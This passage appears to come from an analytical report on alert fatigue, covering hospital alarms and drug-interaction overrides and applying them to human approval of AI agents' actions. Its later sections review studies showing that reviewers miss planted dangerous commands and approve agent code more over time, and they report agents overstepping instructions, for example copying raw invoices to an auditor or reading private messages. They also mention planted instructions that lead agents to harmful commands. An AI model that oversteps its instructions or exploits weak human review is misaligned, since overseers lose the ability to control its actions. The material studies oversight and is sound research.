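In Drew's data, a 30-second delay would have removed 156 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia and kept the 12 that met the guideline for treatment. But it would also have delayed those 12, which signalled life-threatening events in six patients, five of whom died. Waiting half a minute is much easier to justify for a brief dip in oxygen than for a heart rhythm that can kill. Correcting the settings for the patient with 211 alarms an hour would have removed tens of thousands of alarms without delaying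 other patients' alarms.

There is much less evidence that such reductions speed up responses or improve patients' health than there is that most alarms are needless. The observational studies suggest modest gains in speed. If the Swedish relationship is causal, halving the load from 120 alarms an hour to 60 would shorten responses by about half a second for urgent alarms and 12 seconds for the others. The 2017 children's hospital study suggests that two quieter hours would make no difference, although it can't show what years of quieter work would do. Fewer alarms could still be worthwhile because they save nurses' time and let patients sleep.

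Monitor logs make it easy to count alarms but not to judge how staff responded. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a project that targeted low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves. The logs recorded that an alarm had stopped, but not whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen, so an alarm that looks useless in the log may have prompted the right response.

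Measuring responses to important alarms takes far more work. The 2017 study captured 50 actionable alarms in 551 hours of video, or about one every 11 hours. On a similar unit, a trial with 200 actionable alarms in each of two groups would need roughly 4,400 hours of video, and a trial that measured deaths would have to be much larger.

Training may improve responses without reducing alarms. After intensive care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. This is a better measure than speed, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the manual's effect from other changes. More than half the responses were still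 ineffective after the nurses received the manual.

### What carries over to approval requests

A slow response is less of a problem at an approval gate than at a bedside, because the agent waits for an answer. A ten-minute delay is worrying when a patient is ill, but at a gate it only holds up the work and may mean that the reviewer is reading carefully. The equivalent of ignoring an alarm is approving a request unread, which usually makes the response faster. Someone who judged reviewers by response time, as in the hospital setting, could therefore mistake growing carelessness for improvement.

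For the same reason, the accuracy curve needed to price a gate can't be derived from the response times in these studies. Bonafide's figures relate exposure to minutes of delay, and no formula converts those minutes into a share of bad actions approved, because a nurse may make the right or wrong decision however quickly they arrive.

Probability matching is more directly relevant, because a reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would catch only 3% of bad actions. Reviewers who can see useful evidence should do much better, as the students who could check their alarms did. But a programmer with other work to finish resembles the students with extra tasks, and checking an agent's command can take much longer than checking a reading on a screen.

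Nurses' skill at picking out important alarms may transfer less well to reviewing AI actions. Nurses know which patients are fragile, and an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm is recognizably urgent. An approval prompt for a harmful command can look just like the harmless ones before it, especially if an attacker planted the instructions that led to it. Drug alerts that doctors override are a closer parallel to approval requests, because the doctor must make a decision that others can later judge right or wrong.

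## Drug-interaction alerts that doctors override

Some drugs are far more dangerous together than apart. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, give the example of warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. When a doctor orders one of the two on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's other prescriptions, finds the pair on its list of interactions and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, or override the alert and let the order go ahead, often after picking a reason from a menu.

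A doctor who overrides an alert is like a programmer who approves an AI agent's action, and canceling the order is like refusing the action. But doctors judge orders they have just written themselves, so they may have weighed the danger before the alert appears, while a programmer often sees an agent's command for the first time in the approval prompt. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, cite a study in which doctors were aware of 82% of the interactions.

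Many alerts are needless because the software checks only the pair of drugs. Potassium tablets are risky alongside a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium, especially if the patient's blood potassium is already high. According to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021), most systems make little or no use of such details, so the warning appears regardless of the latest blood test result.

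The reasons doctors choose from the menu reveal little about whether they read the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a year of interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital. In 33% of overrides, doctors said they would monitor the patient; in 27%, that they would adjust the dose; and in 26%, that the patient had already tolerated the combination. They gave no reason in 13%. Any of these reasons could be true, but a doctor could also have chosen it because it was the quickest to click. At the Japanese hospital that Nasuhara and colleagues studied, doctors nearly always chose "others".

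### Override rates

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) later found nearly the same range, with average rates from 46% to 96% in 23 studies.

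Many later hospital figures are near the top of that range. Doctors overrode 92% of the 7,098 alerts that Alanazi and colleagues examined. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* gives a rate of about 90% in intensive care. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports an override rate of 95% for 4.4 million alerts of all kinds at two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

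Override rates have also risen within the same institutions. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes two academic medical centers where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. In another study, the rate rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006. Doctors may have become less attentive over those years, but the software may also have become less selective, since the second study counted 105 alerts in 2001 and 420 in 2006.

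### Why an override is not an error

To find out how many overrides are mistakes, researchers have experts check patients' records against guidelines. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Even for one type of alert, drug interactions, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

Disagreement between reviewers can't explain much of that spread, because pairs of reviewers within a study agreed closely (0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement). The studies probably differed in their alerts and in what they counted as appropriate. For example, Wong and colleagues ran two intensive care studies and found that 27% of overrides of kidney-related alerts were appropriate in one and 88% in the other.

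The override rate and the share of appropriate overrides together set an upper limit on the hit rate. If doctors override a share o of alerts, and a share a of those overrides are appropriate, then

hit rate ≤ (1 − o) / (1 − o × a).

The hit rate reaches this limit only if every alert that doctors accepted concerned a bad order, and it is lower if they also canceled some good orders. The table applies the formula to four sets of figures. One comes from Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, which covers 157,000 alerts in the Boston area. Another comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant alerts. The table also uses figures that Chou and colleagues cite from Edrees and colleagues, who studied high-priority alerts at a large academic health system.

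| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston-area outpatients, all types | 52% | 53% | 66% |
| Primary care, screened interaction alerts | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Intensive care, interaction alerts | 90% | 84% | 41% |
| Academic health system, high-priority interaction alerts | 87% | 45% | 21% |

Doctors overrode similar shares of alerts in the last two rows, but the highest possible hit rate is twice as high in intensive care. These upper limits are rough because the primary care researchers sampled overrides only from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, whose judgment may have been worse than average. Experts can also call an override inappropriate because the doctor failed to monitor the patient afterwards, even if the order was reasonable.

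Inappropriate overrides appear to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. Edrees and colleagues found adverse drug events after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. If the inappropriate decisions caused the whole difference, about 20 of them would produce one extra adverse event. But the patients whose doctors overrode alerts inappropriately may have been sicker. Poly and colleagues list five studies that reported more adverse events after inappropriate overrides. Légat and colleagues found only one study of outcomes for allergy alerts, and in that study overrides rarely led to harm.

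Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure fatigue. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is better than counting overrides, but it can miss fatigue if correct overrides count as appropriate responses. If 90% of alerts are trivial, a doctor who overrides every alert unread still responds appropriately 90% of the time. The hit rate, which is the share of important alerts the doctor acts on, would reveal the problem because it would be zero.

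### Too many alerts or too much exposure

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may be cognitively overloaded, with too much information and too little time to pick out what matters, or they may be desensitized, having got used to a particular alert over time. Overload would be a reason to remove uninformative alerts, and desensitization a reason to retire old alerts or change how they look.

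The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centers in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. The median clinician accepted 19% of them.

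Ancker and colleagues then compared clinicians to see what went with a lower acceptance rate, adjusting for the other factors.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats for the same patient in the same year | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | No clear difference |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

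The last result was unexpected. Ancker and colleagues suggest that some unmeasured factor, such as having patients who take many drugs, may explain it.

If the first relationship is causal, extra reminders could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit. Going from three to four increases the volume by a third, but if acceptance drops by 30%, clinicians accept only as many as they would from 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 reminders at the old rate, or about 7% fewer per visit. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the total would fall. At the low end of the confidence interval for that drop, acceptance falls by only 18% and the total rises by 9%. Acceptance also differs from a hit rate, since the extra reminders may have been less relevant.

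The finding on workload is weaker than it looks because Ancker and colleagues counted each clinician's patients and visits per year. A part-time clinician who rushed through crowded sessions could therefore appear to have a light load. The study had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden the first reminder overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient in the same year, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. The difference may reflect fatigue or consistency, since a good reason for overriding a reminder in March can still hold in June.

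To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly launched reminders for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. However, the median clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have become habituated to the familiar format long before the new reminders launched.

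The drug alerts are closer to approval requests, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had almost no room to fall. Acceptance was 16% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, but that difference could have been due to chance. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of the alerts and doctors 0.2%.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, studied alerts that prompted doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and their results look more like habituation. According to Ancker and colleagues, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, a decline they put at 2.7% a week. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives 2.7% every two weeks, which fits better. Over 36 weeks, a relative fall of 2.7% every two weeks would take the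 rate from 50% to about 31%, compared with about 19% if it fell that much every week.

Referrals to the trial dropped from about 33% to 9%, faster than the response rate, according to Health Data Management's *Study*. Doctors were still responding to many alerts but acting on far fewer, so the response rate alone understates the decline. But the 178 doctors received only 907 alerts, about five each, which is little exposure for habituation to develop. Some doctors may also have lost interest in the trial or run out of suitable patients.

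Ancker and colleagues cite two analyses that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override. Van der Sijs's review compared studies whose alerts probably differed in quality as well as number. Bryant and colleagues studied two university hospitals where doctors overrode 93% of alerts, so more alerts could hardly have raised the rate much further. The override rate could also stay steady while the hit rate falls, if doctors accept as many alerts as before but choose them less well.

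When experts reviewed patients' charts for inappropriate overrides of warfarin alerts, the only factor linked to these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. In a randomized trial of public health messages, each extra message a week lowered the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Ancker and colleagues cite both results as evidence for the overload explanation. The evidence that crowding and repetition reduce attention is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for gradual habituation, although no trial has compared how the two causes affect whether decisions are correct.

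### Removing low-value alerts

After one hospital removed irrelevant interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the pharmacists became more attentive, because removing alerts they always overrode would lower the rate by itself. If they had accepted seven alerts in 100 and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would still accept seven, now out of 50, and the override rate would be 86%.

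Chou and colleagues cite a larger change by Daniels and colleagues, who made 30% of interaction alerts more specific to the patient and suppressed another 17%. Overrides fell from 94% to 47%. If the 30% and 17% refer to alerts shown, removing all of those alerts would have lowered the override rate only to about 89%, so clinicians must have accepted more alerts than before. If they refer to rules in the software, a few of which might produce most of the alerts, the change in which alerts were shown could explain much more of the drop.

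Researchers need data on prescriptions or patients to show that the removed alerts had been useless. Muylle and colleagues limited warnings about drugs that raise potassium to patients whose recent blood test showed a level of at least 5 millimoles per liter. Chou and colleagues report that this cut interruptions by 93% without a statistically significant change in cases of high potassium. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that removing about 13,000 noncritical alerts a month did not significantly alter prescribing. In a survey for the same study, 55% of doctors admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, which may explain why the removal changed little.

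A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested whether doctors make better decisions about dangerous drug combinations when they see fewer alerts. Doctors saw warnings only for interactions that experts considered high-risk. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the number of high-risk combinations given to patients fell by 12–14%, that staff monitored more of the remaining ones properly, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. However, only five of the units had used interaction alerts before. The trial introduced alerts in the other four, so the overall figure doesn't isolate the benefit of reducing them.

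### Making alerts harder to override

Hospitals can also make alerts harder to override. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wants to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs must get that day's password from a pharmacist and enter it with a reason. Nasuhara and colleagues found 1,449 such alerts in a year. Many were repeat attempts, some by doctors who had clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning and canceled the order by mistake. Combining repeats left 170 alerts, and doctors overrode 65% of them.

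Inattention probably doesn't explain those overrides, because each required contact with a pharmacist. The patients' records showed no harm from the 111 overridden interactions during up to 28 months of follow-up. This is reassuring, but zero events in 111 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study also had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many of the 59 canceled orders would have gone through without the password requirement.

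Strom and Schinnar describe a randomized trial of a stricter alert at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. Clinicians who tried to combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole saw a "nearly hard-stop" alert, which described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could get past it by calling the pharmacist or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The trial assigned 985 clinicians to this alert and 986 to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk.

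The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The desired response followed 57% of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% of 148 equivalent orders in the other group. The difference lasted until the end of the study, but the share of desired responses declined steadily after the first three months. Even an alert that clinicians couldn't simply click away may have lost some of its effect as they kept seeing it.

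The barrier also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early, although it had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from the comparison group was ethical.

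Those four made up about 8% of the only 52 patients whose orders triggered the hard stop. Such cases could count as successes on the trial's main measure, because a clinician who gave up on a necessary drug did not reorder it. In the price formula for a gate, these delays belong in K, the loss from refusing a good action. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm, because nobody had reviewed how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

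### Whether the alerts prevent harm

In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) combined eight controlled studies of whether interaction alerts protect patients, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they targeted. The odds of such an interaction were 14% lower with alerts, with a confidence interval from 44% lower to 34% higher. Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference could have been due to chance.

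The wider evidence is often poor. Only two of the 13 randomized trials covered by *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic protection against biased assignment. Only about a fifth of the before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes.

In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues compared five Australian hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced electronic records. Two hospitals turned interaction alerts on and three did not. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts and identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) caused harm. The alerts made no significant difference to harm or to the number of interactions the pharmacists considered clinically relevant.

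About one interaction in 186 is harmful, so a doctor who spent a minute on each would need about three hours to reach a harmful one. Even then, the doctor might not recognize it or have a safer drug to offer. Baysari says in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that hospitals that turn on all the interaction alerts won't get the safety benefits they expect.

A later analysis of the same hospitals suggests that doctors responded to the alerts mainly by avoiding combinations that pharmacists considered unimportant. Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drop interaction alerts and associated harm*, studied 1,144 patients who received opioids. The alerts lowered the odds of any potential opioid interaction by 45%, but the odds of a clinically relevant one were 6% higher, with an interval from 28% lower to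 55% higher. That would be closer to a rise in false refusals than to a better hit rate. Only 11 patients came to harm from an opioid interaction, too few to rule out a worthwhile reduction in harm.

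## Tests of people approving AI actions

Long before AI agents began asking for permission, security researchers studied how people respond to warnings about what software is about to do. In 2026, several teams directly tested how people approve AI actions.

### Three weeks of security warnings

Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and had 102 students use it for 15 weekdays. Each day the students chose three of ten unfamiliar apps to install and rank. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

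Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 contained a forbidden permission. The hit rate on those fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks. It fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Rarity can't explain the decline, because more than a third of the warnings were for risky apps. Time on task is also an unlikely cause, since students saw only about five warnings a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by just under 3%. Over 71 warnings, the average for the three weeks, this lowers the predicted hit rate from 89% to about 54%. The odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings, so rest helped but didn't stop the decline.

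Students in both groups could learn that nothing terrible happened after they installed a risky app. Only the appearance of the warnings differed, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings is harder to interpret, because those students may have got used to warnings in general, grown impatient, or reasonably concluded that the threat wasn't real. Vance and colleagues also analyzed only the risky warnings, so we can't tell from their result whether students' criterion rose or their discrimination worsened.

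Two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues are closer to a busy approval gate. In one, people saw a rapid series of identical dialog boxes, and only 14% noticed at once when the text changed. In the other, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, which may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The number of approval requests may therefore understate how many pop-ups a reviewer has had to click through.

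### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, as part of its announcement that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in an environment set up for the test. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

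The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, run on the same commands, blocked 89% of them. The published totals and the number of commands that only the tester or only the check got right are enough to fill in the whole table of tester and check results.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
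| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If anything, the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch.

Because the commands were clearly dangerous, most of the misses look like lapses of attention. If a tester who read the prompt would have refused it 90% of the time, a hit rate of 13.6% means only about 15% of the testers read it. If all of them had read it, their judgment would have to have been very poor to produce the same rate.

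Testers' hit rate also fell during the session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's hit rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognize. If a bad action costs $2,000 and 1% of actions are bad, as in the worked example, an early review would prevent an average of $3.40 in losses. A late review would prevent $1, just enough to pay for the reviewer's time.

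Even so, the decline accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept catching 17% to the end, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, which is 36 fewer misses out of 910, or 4%. A reviewer who starts near 17% has little accuracy to lose, though the testers may have been more accurate on the first few requests, since Anthropic doesn't define "early".

In June 2026, Turan knew of no fatigue curve measured on people reviewing agent actions. Anthropic's figures give two points on such a curve, but they don't show whether accuracy falls steadily, drops after the first few prompts or collapses near the fiftieth. The best number of requests depends on which of these happens.

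### Doubts about the test

The testers had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and a command that wipes a practice environment harms nobody. Someone who understood this could approve everything and finish sooner. Laboratory studies of radiologists have a milder version of this problem. A programmer whose own files are at risk would probably refuse more often, though nobody has measured how much more. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made the testers more careful, or faster if they assumed the vendor was measuring their coding.

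The participants' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the chart caption. A person who tests websites for a living may not recognize a dangerous shell command even after reading it carefully.

Another weakness of the drop from 17% to 5% is that the early and late figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the command's position at random. If the command always appeared after ten minutes, a tester who spent 30 seconds on each prompt would have seen 20 prompts by then, and one who spent ten seconds would have seen 60. The late group would then consist of people who had been clicking quickly from the start, and its hit rate would be low even if nobody's attention had declined. Choosing the position at random would remove most of this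 problem. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of testers in the late group. If there were only 60 testers, a rate of 5% would mean three refusals.

The results also omit false refusals. The check's hit rate of 89% is hard to judge without knowing what share of harmless commands it blocked, because blocking every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The testers' discrimination (d′) cannot be calculated without their false refusal rate either. If they refused 3% of harmless requests, the rate among ordinary users, their d′ was about 0.8, which is very low; at 1%, it was about 1.2.

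Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these numbers to support a change to the product. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that the check would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim that auto mode had stopped every attempt to plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

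The check's 89% may not hold for less obvious dangers. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it missed 17% in an earlier Anthropic test on real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. The testers missed a far larger share, but on different commands, and no one has reported how people would do on the harder set.

### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic's usage data come from people working on their own projects, which removes one objection to the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. If users were simply too tired to read, they would presumably approve the plans too.

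The contrast is weaker evidence of careless approvals than it seems. Users normally reject a plan to ask for a different one, so the 39% includes many plans that were harmless but not what the user wanted. Users have less to disagree with in a permission prompt. Still, the two rates suggest that people engage more readily when asked about the result they want than when asked about a single command needed to reach it.

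Wu and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic finding that users approved 93% of permission prompts. If that figure is comparable with the later 97%, the share of requests that users refuse has more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the more cautious users may have started handling approvals some other way.

Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of those rules cover an entire programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

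*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). The counts don't measure how risky each practice is, since nobody knows how many sessions of each kind went well. But they suggest that a gate's hit rate describes only part of its performance, because users will stop reviewing actions if the gate annoys them enough.

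Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action at production level, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity tested.

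Users chose their own mode, and that choice could explain the whole difference. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, so users who follow this advice will use manual approval for the work where production-level harm is possible.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, all flagged. If the safety system also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto-mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes produced the same number of harmful sessions. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode, preferably for similar work.

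Such comparisons will probably get harder. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so the people who still answer permission prompts will increasingly be those who chose to keep them. They may be unusually careful or do unusually risky work.

### Low accuracy in short sessions

In other experiments, people missed many bad actions within the first dozen or so requests, before fatigue had much time to develop. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about bad actions. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the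 approval prompt alone contains no sign of trouble.

Four groups of 20 people saw prompts with different amounts of information. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formulas.

| What the prompt showed | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s | 1.3 | 0.75 |
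| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 s | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 s | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 s | 1.8 | 0.19 |

Reviewers shown the short description, the usual kind of prompt, approved more than half of the bad actions. Fuller prompts made reviewers better at telling bad actions from good ones and also more inclined to refuse in general. The gain from rearranging the facts is uncertain, with an interval from 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to four points more. Supplying the facts brought a larger gain but took about twice the reading time.

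Half of the requests were bad, so these reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. At a real approval gate, where nearly every request is harmless, the low-prevalence effect would probably lower the hit rate further. The volunteers' 45% and the testers' 13.6% come from different tasks, but the gap is in the direction one would expect when bad actions go from common to very rare.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people with no software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. For another 44 people, a model let eight harmless actions through and left them to decide on the other ten,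 including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

Cutting the number of requests by almost half therefore didn't help, even though it raised the base rate at the gate from 39% to 70%. The difference between the groups is small enough that it could be due to chance. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, in which case there was no decline for the shorter list to prevent. The result is a reason not to expect fewer prompts to improve accuracy at a gate where the load wasn't heavy to begin with.

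Some of the misses in Yan's study may reflect disagreement about which actions are bad. Among participants asked to review every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were traveling. Excluding the phone call raises this group's hit rate to 68%.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the record of an agent's steps. With the existing display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

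### Programmers who got better

In one recent experiment, programmers caught more silent defects in a coding agent's work later in the session. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 programmers two rounds of three tasks with the agent. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with an error that made the automatic tests fail, and one with a silent defect that passed the tests. Programmers found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%).

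The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so easier tasks in the second round can't explain the improvement. Between rounds, they showed the programmers how their first three programs had really performed. That feedback may have made them more careful, much as periodic feedback helped people in the monitoring experiment. Practice could also have helped, and the study can't separate the two effects because it had no group without feedback.

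The effect of a warning seems to have faded quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed a lot in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

Programmers were poor judges of their own performance. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of that difference must be the time it takes to make the repair.

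The programmers' results don't contradict the decline in Anthropic's test, because the tasks differed. The programmers reviewed six finished pieces of work, four of them defective, and learned how they had done halfway through. Anthropic's testers answered dozens of brief prompts, nearly all harmless, and got no feedback on the one that mattered. Reviewers may show no decline at all when requests are few and substantial and they learn the outcomes.

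### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

The experiments last minutes or hours, but many reviewers approve AI work for months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain projects. An agent submits a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

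Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal stages.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

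These approval rates look low compared with the 97% in Claude Code because about 61% of the early reviews gave no verdict. Among reviews with a verdict, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in approval. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so the work hadn't obviously become easier. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. The rise also seemed to follow the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. This last check is weak because every reviewer's count increases over time, and the typical person had done only 17 reviews.

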